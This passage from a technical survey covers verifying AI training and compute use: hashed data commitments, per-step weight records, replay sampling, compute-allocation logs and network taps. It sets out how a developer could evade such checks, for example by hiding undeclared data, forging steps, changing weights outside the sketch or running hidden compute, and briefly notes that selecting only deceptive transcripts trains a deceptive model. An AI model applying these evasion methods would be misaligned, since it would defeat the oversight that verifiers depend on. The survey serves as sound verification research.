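The usual remedy is *canonical formatting*, which means converting every text to the same encoding, line breaks and spacing before hashing it. *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) standardizes spacing so that code matches a copy with different indentation. This approach can still miss copies. Marone and Van Durme searched the Pile for test documents from translation competitions, which they had rebuilt by joining separate lines. Some copies no longer matched because the paragraph breaks were lost, so the overlap they found was only a minimum.

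Different texts can also have the same standard form. In Python, indentation affects what a program does, so two different programs can become identical if the standard form drops indentation. A developer that hashed only the standard form could later open the leaf as either program. The developer should therefore commit to two hashes, one of the exact bytes for replay and one of the standard form for searches.

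Smaller leaves make a search less sensitive to edits. Marone and Van Durme split the corpus into non-overlapping 50-character pieces and compare them with every 50-character stretch of the text in question. Any exact copy of 99 characters or more must contain at least one whole piece. In a large part of the Pile, about 1.6% of 50-character pieces also occurred elsewhere, compared with 79% of 10-character pieces, so a 50-character match is seldom a coincidence. But a developer that wanted to hide a text could change one character in every 50, and a paraphrase would go undetected. Absence proofs are therefore much better at clearing a developer of an accusation it had no reason to expect than at enforcing a ban it knew about from the start.

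Media companies face the same problem with edited photographs. Balan and colleagues explain that C2PA, an industry standard for recording where images come from, has "hard bindings", which are ordinary hashes, and "soft bindings", such as fingerprints that survive cropping or reformatting. These fingerprints are useful for finding similar items, but they cannot serve as commitments because they are designed to give the same value for different inputs.

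A better solution is to choose the search method later. If the developer has committed to the exact text, it can open all of it inside a trusted cluster, where the verifier can run the best paraphrase search available at the time. ZkAudit, a system described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), aims to do this without opening the data. The developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later choose a function, such as a count of documents similar to a given one, and receive the result with a proof that it is correct. According to Meiklejohn and colleagues, however, no proof system had yet handled the training of large models with reasonable overhead.

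Testing the model itself can provide evidence about its training data that does not depend on exact wording. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, compare how two models rank a dataset's tokens by probability. The rankings agree more closely when neither model has seen the dataset than when one has trained on it. In all their experiments, the test correctly identified models that had not trained on the dataset, but it works only on whole datasets, not on single documents. For single texts, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) shows how a developer could prove in zero knowledge that it had correctly computed a score based on the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. A high score suggests that the model trained on the text, but the proof does not make that evidence any stronger.

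### Who can ask about a document

Without salts, anyone who has the hashes can test whether a document they possess is in the data, which some open projects want. *StarCoder* (2023), a paper on an open model for writing code, describes a public 26 GB file, about 3% of the size of the training data, that anyone can use to check whether the data included a piece of code. The file is a *Bloom filter*, a long row of bits in which each 50-character piece of the data switches on a few positions determined by its hash. The filter never misses a piece that is present, but it sometimes reports one that is not. Marone and Van Durme give a false-match rate of one in a thousand for a similar file covering the Pile. People can run the check on their own computers, so nobody else learns what they are looking for.

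The same openness would be dangerous for a secret corpus, because a rival could reconstruct private text. Marone and Van Durme point out that if a filter contained every overlapping piece, an attacker who knew one piece could try every possible next token, keep the one that matched, and continue to the end of the document. If the pieces do not overlap, the attacker has to guess a whole new piece each time. Liu and Sharma record overlapping runs of tokens, so their hashes would need protection if the data were secret.

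Salts stop these attacks, but they also stop outsiders from checking for themselves that a document is absent from the training data. Outsiders have to ask the developer, which may refuse and will learn what they asked. A state that asks whether a rival's model trained on a stolen document, for example, reveals that it has noticed the theft. The tree of Meiklejohn and colleagues removes only the need to trust the developer's answer. An agreement would still have to oblige the developer to reply, and limit the number of questions so that the verifier could not work through millions of guesses. If the two sides ran the search inside a trusted cluster, the verifier could also hide its questions from the developer.

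Salts are the safer choice for records meant to stay sealed for years, because a developer can always reveal more later but cannot withdraw an unsalted hash.

### Deleting a document from a sealed record

European law gives people the right, in many cases, to have an organization erase their personal data. A training corpus taken from the web contains a great deal of such data, so this right can conflict with a commitment, which is useful only if the developer keeps the record. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, addressed a similar conflict in July 2026 in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The guidelines deal mainly with ledgers that many parties share, and partly exclude those that a single organization controls, but their reasoning about hashes also applies to training records.

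The board considers a salted hash of personal data to be personal data itself. If the organization deletes the salt, the hash should no longer be linkable to the person, provided that the salt was long, random and never leaked, and that nobody has broken the hash function. The organization must also delete the original data and anything else that could identify the person. The board is more confident about *perfectly hiding* commitments, which become useless once the data and the secret are deleted. It advises against putting even hashed personal data on a blockchain.

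A developer can come very close to perfect hiding with an ordinary hash by using a longer salt. With a 256-bit salt and a 256-bit hash, a wrong guess at the document would produce the published hash with only about one salt on average, and often with none, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could rule out many guesses. With a 512-bit salt, each possible document would produce that hash with around 2^256 salts, so even that attacker would learn practically nothing, as long as the hash function behaves like a random one.

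In a simple salted tree, the developer can delete a document by destroying it and its salt while keeping the leaf's hash, so all other proofs still work. In the tree of Meiklejohn and colleagues, destroying the salt is not enough, because the document's address does not depend on it. Anyone with the secret key could compute the address of a suspected document and check for a leaf there. The developer would have to either publish a new root for a tree without that leaf or destroy the key as well, which would end its ability to answer questions about any document.

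Deleting documents also prevents replay of the intervals that used them, because replay needs every token in an interval. If a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer deletes 10,000 randomly placed documents, almost certainly no interval remains intact. With 100,000 intervals, about 10% are damaged. A dishonest developer could also destroy incriminating documents and claim it was responding to privacy requests. To make this harder, developers could be required to log each deletion with its date and leaf number and have a data protection authority countersign the entry.

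Legislators could avoid much of the problem by requiring developers to keep training records for a fixed period. The EDPB notes that European rules on crypto-assets and money laundering already require firms to keep some customer data for at least five years. The law is still unsettled. The law firm Slaughter and May criticizes the final guidelines for leaving several important uncertainties unresolved. Gornitzky, another firm, reports in *EDPB Publishes New Guidance on Blockchain, Anonymisation and Web Scraping for AI* (2026) that the board is consulting on drafts about anonymization and about collecting web data for AI.

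Erasing a document from the record does not remove its influence on the weights. Balan and colleagues treat removing that influence as a separate stage, "machine unlearning", which a developer would need to prove separately.

### Text that the model writes during training

Developers also train on text that AI models have written. Text generated before the run begins can go into the corpus tree like any other document, with a note of which model wrote it. Reinforcement learning, in which a program or a person scores the model's attempts at a task, produces transcripts during the run, so the developer has to commit to them as they appear.

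A hash chain suits this purpose. Each entry would need to contain:

- the task and the hash of the weights that attempted it
- the random seed and the text that the model produced
- everything that came back from outside tools, such as search results
- the score, and whether the transcript went into a training batch

The developer would give the verifier the latest hash at short intervals, as with a compute log. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a paper on pricing training data, proposes a similar combination of salted commitments, a document tree and a hash-chained training ledger. Liu and Sharma's system hashes each batch before the update that uses it, so a developer cannot choose the data afterwards to suit the new weights. They tested it on models learning from existing text, but hashing before each update would also work for transcripts.

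Where generation is repeatable, a verifier could recreate the text from the recorded weights and seed, which would expose a transcript that the developer had written elsewhere and presented as the model's own. But the verifier cannot repeat a search of the web as it was in 2026, or a human's judgment of an answer. A developer could bring forbidden text into training disguised as a search result, so document searches should also cover tool results.

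The record should also include the attempts that the developer discarded, because selecting attempts shapes what the model learns. A developer that kept only the attempts in which the model deceived its user would train a deceptive model, even though the model really wrote all of the text.

### Signatures on models and datasets

Companies already sign finished models on a large scale. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group CoSAI, recommends that the publisher hash each of a model's files, list the hashes in a standard format called a manifest, and sign the list. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, which comes from another industry group, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The chipmaker NVIDIA has used it since March 2025 for every model it publishes in its own catalog.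 According to OpenSSF, Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, has also built it in.

Signing a model takes little time. Meiklejohn and colleagues needed 32 minutes to hash the 2.3 terabytes of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, and the signature added less than a second. Signing is voluntary, though, and studies from 2023 and 2024 found that fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, used an older signing method.

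The same approach is less developed for datasets, but CoSAI expects it to work for them once the software is ready. The SciPy talk *From Model to Trust* (2025) presented an extension of the method to datasets. In 2026, Liu and Sharma opened a public leaderboard that compares the data hashes from a training run with a library of known corpora and shows how much of the text matches. It can only match text that is already in the library.

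A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. It can also cover a statement that a model came from a particular dataset, but readers have to trust the signer that the statement is true. CoSAI's remedy for a false statement is to trust that signer less in future. Rival states would need the stronger checks, but they could still use part of the existing system. The signing tools can record a file's hash in a public append-only log without recording the file itself, so a developer could register the root of a salted data tree there today.

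## Committing to the weights at every step, 2026

Hashes of the training data commit the developer to a claim about what the model was trained on. To show that these data and nothing else produced the weights, the developer also has to record the weights throughout training. Practical designs before 2026 recorded only occasional checkpoints, so a developer could change the weights substantially between two checkpoints without recording how.

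### What can happen between checkpoints

*OVIG* divides a run of N steps into N/s intervals of s steps each, with a committed training state at both ends of each interval. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps in intervals of 1,000, and the verifier has enough computing power to replay one interval, or 1% of the run. A developer with 1,000 false steps can put them all in the same interval and have a 99% chance of escaping detection. If the developer has to commit to its state after every step, the verifier can use the same computing power to check 1,000 single steps drawn at random from the whole run. The chance that every draw misses is then about 0.99^1,000, or one in 23,000.

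Short replays also allow a tighter tolerance for numerical differences. This makes it harder to hide the small additions of data that Choi and colleagues could not rule out with checkpoints 1,000 steps apart.

Committing at every step seemed impractical, however. Liu and Sharma call the slowness of producing evidence this often the key drawback of proof-of-learning. A 405-billion-parameter model has 810 GB of weights. Hashing them would take 11 minutes at the speed Meiklejohn and colleagues measured on a machine with 128 virtual processors, whereas a training step takes seconds. Replaying a step also requires the actual weights and optimizer values from before it, not just a hash. Somebody has to keep them until it is clear whether the step will be checked, but the GPUs normally overwrite them at once.

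### The record in Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's system, Training Witnesses, appeared in September 2026. It computes a short sketch of the weights instead of hashing them all, and it replays the selected steps during the run, on the developer's own GPUs. The result is a certificate that a verifier can check on one processor core. It begins with a *root record*, which contains:

- a random number that is valid for one run only
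- the time, and the version and settings of the recording program
- a hash of the initial weights and optimizer values
- a hash of the code for one training step
- the first in a series of public keys

The code has to be self-contained and below a size limit. Otherwise the developer could hide text inside it and train the model on data that don't appear in any batch.

Every training step then adds an *update record*, which the recording program writes in a fixed order:

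1. It records the state before the step, as a sketch of the weights, a hash of the optimizer values and two hashes of the data batch.
2. The GPUs carry out the step, and the program records the new weights and optimizer values in the same way.
3. It hashes everything recorded so far and turns the result into a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.01 or less, it replays the step.
4. In a replay, it restores the earlier state and runs the committed code again. It compares the sketch of the weights, all the optimizer values and one randomly chosen weight.
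5. If the developer wants to release a checkpoint, the program adds a full hash of the weights and the values of some randomly chosen ones.

The verifier checks that the state after each step matches the state before the next, that the program replayed the right steps, and that the released model's sketch appears in the certificate.

The random number depends on the result of the step, so the developer has to commit to that result before anyone knows whether the step will be checked. But if the developer could compute the number, it could keep altering a false step slightly until the number came out above 0.01, which would usually happen on the first attempt. The program therefore mixes a secret into the hash and changes the secret after each use.

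To make replay possible, the program copies the optimizer values to ordinary memory while the GPUs are working, and discards the copy if it does not need it. It recovers the old weights by subtracting the update from the new ones. It can also copy only every N steps and replay from the last copy. If one copy costs γ, replaying one step costs ε, and the program checks each step with probability p, the average cost per step is

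γ/N + ½ · ε · p · (N − 1).

Copying less often reduces memory traffic but makes each replay longer. If a copy takes a tenth as long as replaying a step and p is 1%, copying every four or five steps minimizes the total time spent on copying and replay.

### How the sketch works

A layer's weights form a matrix θ. The program multiplies it by a fixed matrix Q, which has far fewer columns than θ, and hashes the product:

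r = θQ, and then H(r).

The columns of Q are *orthonormal*, meaning each has length one and is at right angles to the others. If Q has the single column (2, 3, 6)/7, multiplying the row of weights (1, 2, 3) by Q gives (2 + 6 + 18)/7 = 26/7. Changing any one weight changes this result, but changing two can leave it the same, as with the row (4, 0, 3), which also gives 26/7.

Liu and Sharma prove the general rule that if the l columns of Q are drawn at random, any change the sketch misses must alter at least l + 1 weights in each row it affects. With rows of 4,096 weights and a sketch 1% as wide, Q has 41 columns, so an undetected change must alter at least 42 weights in each affected row.

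The program hashes the optimizer values differently. It multiplies them by fresh secret numbers each time and then discards those numbers, so nobody can recompute the hash later. This is a serious limitation for a record meant to stay sealed, because a verifier in 2036 would need the saved optimizer values to resume the run exactly but could not check them against the certificate. To make that check possible, the developer would have to add an ordinary hash of the full training state at each checkpoint.

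### Hashing the tokens and signing the chain

For the data, the program computes a *rolling hash* of every run of L tokens, where L is 32 in Liu and Sharma's sample code:

F = t1 · a^(L−1) + t2 · a^(L−2) + … + tL (mod p)

Here t1 to tL are the tokens' numbers, a is a fixed base and p is a large prime. Each value is quick to compute because it follows from the one before. With L = 3, a = 10 and p = 97, the tokens 3, 1, 4 give 314 mod 97 = 23. If the next token is 1, the program removes the 3's contribution, multiplies by 10 and adds 1, which gives 44, the same as 141 mod 97.

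Collisions are easy to construct with such a simple formula, but they can only make an absent passage look present. A passage of 32 tokens or more in a batch always leaves its hashes in the record, so if any of them is missing, the passage was not in the batch. The program also computes an ordinary cryptographic hash of each batch to commit to its exact contents.

Each update record then goes into a signed hash chain:

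entry_i = (record_i, H(entry_(i−1)), key_(i+1), signature_i)

Here key_(i+1) is the public key for checking the next signature. Each private key signs one entry, and the program hashes that key to get the next private key. As in Schneier and Kelsey's logs, anyone who knows the first secret can produce a complete false chain, so the developer must never learn a key in use on its own machines.

### Tests with up to two billion parameters

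Liu and Sharma tested the system on GPT-style models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters, and it replayed 1% of the steps. With the largest model split across two H100 GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much GPU memory. These measurements come from runs of 100 million tokens on two GPUs, while a frontier run uses thousands of GPUs and trillions of tokens. In the smaller runs, the overhead grew with model size at roughly the same rate as the resources needed for training.

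To measure detection, they replaced, added or removed training sequences. The system almost always caught these changes when they involved enough sequences to poison a model, according to earlier research, and the detection rates closely matched the theory. The statistical tests of Choi and colleagues did worse and could not reliably detect additions. This comparison is a little unfair because it leaves out the replays that Choi and colleagues rely on to find additions.

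The changes were spread evenly over the run, which makes them much easier to catch. Suppose a developer secretly trains on a million tokens. If it puts 1,000 of them into each of 1,000 steps, replaying 1% of the steps will almost certainly expose it. But the GPT-2 model that Choi and colleagues trained took in 491,520 tokens per step, so the million tokens would fit into about two steps of a similar run. Replaying 1% of the steps would then have a 2% chance of detecting them, and replaying 10% would raise that to only 19% while taking ten times the computation. Detection is harder still for larger models, because developers usually train them with more tokens per step, while the number of samples a poisoner needs stays nearly constant, according to research that Liu and Sharma cite.

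Other experiments confirm that sampling works about as well as the formula predicts. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, and forged the last part of some runs. They replayed ten randomly chosen 50-step segments from each run.

| Share of the run that was forged | Runs that should pass, at most | Runs that passed |
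|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

In the worst case, 22 of 45 forged runs passed. In 21 of them, the draw missed every forged segment. The other passed because 35 of the 50 steps in a partly forged segment were genuine, and the remaining error was within the tolerance, which was very loose for that network. Requiring an exact match would have exposed it. For a single altered segment, Nguyen and colleagues put the chance of detection at 1.5 to 12%.

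They also tried a record that needed fewer resources, a set of statistics about each step's gradient (the direction in which training shifts the weights). These statistics exposed some kinds of tampering, but a forger could copy them from genuine steps. The best detector then ranked a forged run as more suspicious than an honest one only 56% of the time, barely better than chance, so someone still has to repeat the computation to check a run.

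### Changes that the sketch cannot see

Even a replay of the right step may not be enough in Training Witnesses, because Q is public. A developer can choose a change to the weights that leaves the sketch exactly as it was. The only remaining protection for the weights at that step is the single random weight that the program compares. Liu and Sharma bound the chance of catching such a change from below by

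p · G/n,

where p is the chance of a replay, G is the smallest number of weights that the hidden change can alter, and n is the number of weights in the model. For one altered row in a model of two billion weights, with the 41-column sketch above, this is 0.01 × 42/(2 × 10^9), or about one in five billion.

Such a small change might be useless to a developer, so Liu and Sharma tested whether a useful one could stay hidden. They tried to change a 100-million-parameter model's behavior on chosen texts while preserving both its sketch and its behavior on training texts. In one version they restricted the changes to directions that the sketch should miss. The sketch still detected every attempt they report. However, a 41-column sketch leaves 4,055 of a row's 4,096 dimensions free, and in exact arithmetic it would miss any change confined to those dimensions. Rounding errors therefore probably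 contributed to the detections, and a more careful attacker might reduce them.

A full hash has no such blind spot, and it may be practical if the GPUs compute it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect an H100 to hash 80 to 120 GB a second. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama model on 16,384 of these GPUs. If each GPU held a different share of the weights and optimizer values, each would have about 250 MB to hash, which would take 2.5 milliseconds at 100 GB a second. This estimate suggests that a developer whose training is exactly repeatable could do without the sketch, but nobody has reported a full-scale test.

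### A secret program on the developer's machines

Training Witnesses assumes that the developer controls its training code, data, memory and storage, but cannot copy, imitate or modify the core of the recording program. This core holds the signing keys and the secrets that determine which steps to replay. To protect them, Liu and Sharma use *white-box cryptography*, which obfuscates a program so that even someone who can run and inspect it should be unable to extract its keys.

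In place of a full professional security audit, they gave the software to an AI agent running the model Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a valid certificate for a model trained on undeclared data. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours. This result is weak evidence of what a national intelligence agency could do in a year.

Rival states would have good reasons to refuse such a program. The verifying state would have to believe that its rival could not break software running on the rival's own hardware. The developing state would have to run code it could not read, perhaps supplied by the verifying state, next to the weights of its best model. Letting the developing state study the code first would reassure it, but would give the verifying state more reason to worry that the software could be broken. The system is better suited to its original purpose, a public leaderboard for research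 models, where developers would have less reason to cheat.

The keys have to stay secret only until the run ends and the verifier has the last hash of the chain, rather than for decades.

As an alternative, Liu and Sharma propose running the core in a *zkVM*, a virtual machine that produces a zero-knowledge proof that a program ran correctly. Their formal security argument assumes this version, but they give no timings for it. A zkVM would remove the need for unreadable code, but the developer running it could see everything inside. The developer could then predict which steps the program would replay, unless the random numbers came from somewhere else.

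Nguyen and colleagues suggest using public randomness generated only after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. They also point out that if the verifier draws a fixed total of ten segments and reveals them as the run proceeds, the developer can safely cheat once it has seen all ten. The draw should therefore wait until the developer has committed to the whole run.

### A sealed seed and a root for every layer

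Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a design in June 2026 in which the verifier supplies the randomness and the developer needs no secret program. Before training, the developer publishes

h = H(H(arch_spec) || MerkleRoot(dataset) || MerkleRoot(w0)).

Here w0 stands for the initial weights, and arch_spec is a machine-readable description of one complete training step. It covers the model's layers, the optimizer, the number formats, the order of the data, the random seeds, and how the GPUs divide the work and combine their results. The developer keeps this description private and can also add a hash of promises about the run, such as a maximum number of operations. Each checked step then includes a running total of operations, which must stay below that maximum.

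Committing to the initial weights, w0, does not show where they came from. A developer could train on forbidden data first, call the result w0 and then train honestly from there. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave this problem to a later version, and Liu and Sharma rely on the verifier to inspect the initial weights. Choi and colleagues use a public program to generate the initial weights from a hash of the dataset, which would solve the problem for a model trained from scratch.

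At every training step, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six arrays of numbers, or *tensors*, in each layer. These are the layer's input and output, the output of its attention operation, and the queries, keys and values that attention works on. All six are intermediate results, not weights. Their roots let a verifier check one operation in one layer without repeating the whole step, and each layer's output root must equal the next layer's input root. The Llama model has 126 layers, so each step produces 756 roots, or about 24 KB at 32 bytes each.

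The developer also commits to the weights and optimizer values after every step and links the steps in a chain:

A_t = H(A_(t−1) || C_t || n_t || t)

C_t is the commitment to the state and tensors of step t, and n_t is a fingerprint of the traffic between machines, supplied by a network tap. The selection of steps then works as follows:

1. Before training, the verifier draws a secret random seed and gives the developer a commitment to it.
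2. The developer trains the model and hands over the chain as it grows.
3. At the end, the verifier signs the last link, which fixes the whole chain.
4. The verifier opens its seed, and a public function turns the seed into a list of steps, layers and individual numbers to check.

The developer cannot know the sample in advance, and the verifier cannot change it after seeing the chain to look for trade secrets. If the developer cannot open a selected item, the verifier rejects the run rather than drawing a replacement. The developer can open the items in a trusted cluster or, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues intend, with a zero-knowledge proof that keeps the data and weights private.

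### What this design would catch and cost

If 1% of the numbers in a tensor were changed, checking 4,605 of them at random would miss the change with a probability of only 10^−20. Across a whole run, the odds of detection are the same as for any other method that replays a sample of steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that their method detects bulk cheating but is not certain to catch cheating at a single targeted step.

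A compute cap is easier to enforce. Suppose the developer trains on α times as much data as it declared. A share 1 − 1/α of the steps then uses undeclared data, and a verifier who checks the inputs of Q random steps detects this with probability

1 − α^(−Q).

For 99% confidence, the verifier needs two checks if the developer used ten times the declared data, seven if it used twice as much, and 49 if it used 10% more. This assumes the extra steps are in the chain. If the developer left them out, only the network tap could reveal them.

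The overhead figures for this design are less certain than those for Training Witnesses. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the overhead of making training repeatable on a model with 7 billion parameters. They estimate that the six roots per layer add 0.5 to 1.5% to training, using a hashing program they have not yet optimized. They give 1.6 to 3.3% for a simpler version, and note that the figures still need testing under realistic training workloads. Their total of about 2 to 10% for a 405-billion-parameter model is therefore a projection. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years.

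So far, the design applies only to *dense* models, which use all their weights for every token, and only to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

| Not yet covered | What the record would need |
|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network | A commitment to which parts processed each token |
| Reinforcement learning | Seeds for the generated text, and a commitment to the program or model that scores it |
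| Training across several data centers | Consistent traffic records from links that different parties control |
| Traffic between GPUs inside one machine | Trusted hardware in the GPUs, since a network tap cannot see this traffic |

These gaps are large because many leading models are mixtures of experts and rely heavily on reinforcement learning. But the gaps mostly concern the proofs and the outside evidence. A developer can already hash its full training state after every step of any run, including mixture-of-experts and reinforcement learning runs, and the verifier's sealed seed can be used to select which steps to replay in a trusted cluster. The developer must be able to reproduce the state before any selected step, either from storage or by replaying exactly from an earlier checkpoint.

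## Compute logs and the problem of the run nobody recorded

A developer can commit to every step of a declared training run, open every item that a verifier selects, pass every replay, and still have trained another model without declaring it. Shavit's chip snapshots could reveal the undeclared run, but they need special firmware on every chip. A more general approach is to account for the developer's chip-hours. A verifier that knows how many chips the developer owns can calculate how many chip-hours are available and ask the developer to show that its declared work used nearly all of them.

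### Making the chip-hours add up

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and reports every two weeks. In that time the chips can supply 100,000 × 24 × 14 = 33.6 million chip-hours. The developer divides these in its log as follows.

| Entry in the log | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Declared jobs | 30.2 million | 90% |
| Idle chips | 2.4 million | 7% |
| Unexplained | 1.0 million | 3% |

A hidden run could be much larger than the unexplained 3%. If the verifier can measure the declared jobs only to within 5%, those jobs may have taken 1.5 million fewer chip-hours than the log shows. If nobody checked the chips logged as idle, they may have been part of the hidden run. Together, these gaps leave room for 4.9 million chip-hours. With chips that perform 10^15 operations a second at 40% utilization, that is 7 × 10^24 operations. A developer that exploited the same gaps for a year could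 hide a run of 1.8 × 10^26 operations, six times a legal cap of 3 × 10^25. Confirming that the idle chips were idle would roughly halve the size of the possible hidden run. Random measurement errors tend to cancel out over a year, but a developer that knows the tolerance can use all of it in every period.

The declared jobs are hard to measure because a replay confirms what a job calculated, but not how long the original chips took. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the time:

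chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Utilization can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job and the hardware. Baker and colleagues want the verifier to assume a high value, so that a developer cannot gain hidden hours by working more efficiently than expected. But a high value risks a false alarm against an honest developer. If the verifier assumes 40% utilization, a run of 3 × 10^25 operations on the chips above accounts for 20.8 million chip-hours. A developer that achieved only 35% would have used 23.8 million, and could not explain the other 3 million. The verifier could reduce this risk by basing its assumption on rates that similar clusters have achieved, or by helping the developer reach the assumed rate.

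Recomputation causes a further discrepancy. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a developer declares a run of 10^25 operations, but its chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. A developer could falsely claim to recompute and use the extra operations for something else. The code in a committed training transcript shows whether the program recomputes. Baker and colleagues also suggest that the developer supply the original full-speed version of its code, so that the verifier can count the operations properly.

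### A log format from November 2026

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) contains the most detailed public proposal for such a log. Dean and Larsen want AI companies to slow down by spending less of their compute on making AI more capable, and the log is meant to show that a company has done so. Every entry gives the chip-hours a job used, the type of chip and the time window. The other fields depend on the kind of work.

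| Kind of work | Who ran it | What it ran on | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets | The AI agent that started the job, and any jobs and agents that the job started |
| Serving customers | The customer's access key or login | Model, tokens and transcript | Whether the work feeds into training |
| Using models internally | Access key | Model, tokens and transcript | Whether the work feeds into training, and any research jobs it launched |
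| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model, tokens and transcript | The work it monitors |

The links between entries matter because AI agents now start many jobs themselves, and an auditor needs to trace a project from one job to the next. Some customers' contracts forbid the company to keep their data, so their jobs have no transcripts and nobody can rerun them later. A dishonest company might therefore file its own research under such a customer's name.

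The company then converts all its chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. The conversion ratio affects the result. Suppose a company uses 20,000 newer chips for capabilities research and 40,000 H100s for other work. If it counts each newer chip as three H100s, capabilities research takes 60% of its compute. If it counts each as 2.5, the share falls to 56%. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their ratios.

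Next, AI models and human reviewers sort the jobs into those that help make AI more capable and those that don't. Dean and Larsen admit that this line is hard to draw. The company also estimates its idle compute, which includes spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use. In their example, capabilities research takes 64% of total compute and serving customers takes 19%. Another 2% goes to serving customers whose conversations feed back into capabilities work, 4% to classifiers that look for misuse, and 4% to other research. The remaining 7% is idle.

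A company might publish these figures every two weeks, along with its method and estimated error rate. It would also describe about 30 projects that it had classed as unrelated to capabilities, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure, and the company would publish any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen recommend publishing the disclosure where false reports carry penalties. Companies could at first include it in the safety framework they file under SB 53, a California law, and later in their financial reports.

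They consider this basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with 100,000 H100s could still hide the work of 6,000 of them. In a year, at 40% utilization, those chips could perform 7.6 × 10^25 operations.

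Whether this error is acceptable depends on the rule. In the version on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. A company that reported 15% might be using 21%, which would weaken the slowdown without ending it. But the same error would make it impossible to enforce a ban on single training runs above 3 × 10^25 operations.

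In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development, short of switching off the chips, needs disclosures of this kind. Suppose companies agree to wait several months before using a new model internally. The rule does not mention compute, but a company could break it on chips that auditors don't monitor. Auditors therefore have to check that the compute they can see is allocated as claimed and that there is no other compute. The same applies to a rule that every model run with a safety monitor, since a company could turn the monitor off on hidden chips.

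Lifland also objects to plans that delay only large training runs, because researchers would keep finding better algorithms during the delay and AI could then advance suddenly when training resumed. To verify that algorithmic research has slowed too, auditors need to know how much compute goes into it. Lifland holds these views with medium confidence.

### What a hash chain would add to an audit

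An auditor who arrives at the end of a two-week period sees the database as it is that day. The company may have edited it since the work was done, and may edit it again after the auditor leaves. Dean and Larsen's log fields and published disclosure do not include a hash or any other commitment, and Lifland's definition of a verified disclosure does not require one. Hash-chaining the log would be a very small addition to their proposals. If a company published one hash with each disclosure, a year's hashes would take up 832 bytes.

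The main benefit of publishing the hashes would be that a company could not move a job from "capabilities" to "safety" years later, or delete an entry that has become embarrassing. Publishing them hourly rather than every two weeks would better protect recent entries.

A Merkle tree could also improve the auditor's sampling. Crosby and Wallach's history tree can store the largest number beneath each node, and a compute log could store the total chip-hours instead. The root would then commit the company to its total. Suppose the total is 33.6 million and the auditor draws chip-hour 20,000,000 at random. If the left half of the tree contains 18 million chip-hours, the auditor looks for chip-hour 2,000,000 in the right half. The company opens one branch after another until it reaches a single job, and at every node the auditor checks that the two totals below add up to the total stored there.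 Large jobs are more likely to be drawn than small ones, as Dean and Larsen want, and the company has no influence over the draw.

A company that is hiding work has a reason to exaggerate its declared jobs, because larger jobs appear to account for more of its capacity. For example, it could list the same chip under two jobs for the same hour. If the company sorts the entries by chip and time, the auditor can look for such overlaps. Reserving one leaf for each chip-hour would prevent them.

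A hash chain is most useful for work that the company saw no reason to hide at the time. It would not expose a fake job that the company logged from the start.

### Traffic hashes from devices that the developer does not control

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* is a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organization. It assumes a more hostile situation, in which a government and all its companies work together to deceive a rival. Cankaya expects that totals, such as the number of operations in a training run or the share of compute used for training, will not be enough to stop covert development. The verifier needs evidence of each job, captured by equipment that the developer cannot program.

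The developer's servers sit in sealed groups that can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables. Glass splitters copy the light in each cable to a network tap, a simple circuit with no software. The record then builds up as follows:

1. The tap hashes the traffic in small groups of packets. It does not identify their contents.
2. The hashes travel over a fiber that splits, so both sides receive them. Each side notes the time of arrival. If the tap sent its own timestamps, someone could hide stolen data in their last digits.
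3. The developer recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sends nothing else.
4. The developer keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it exactly, and writes a *manifest*. This is a list of what each stretch of hashes covers, such as the answer to a particular request.
5. At any later date, the verifier picks random intervals and asks the developer to open them.

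The opening takes place in a sealed environment inside the developer's data center. The environment contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes and the manifest, reruns the work and tests whether it complied with the rules. The verifier learns the verdict only if all the clusters agree. Only hashes and these agreed verdicts leave the building.

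The tap splits traffic without regard to file boundaries, so the verifier has to choose intervals long enough to contain whole files. If the developer shares a simplified manifest, the verifier can also target particular kinds of work. The developer would also need to supply a salt for traffic that is easy to guess.

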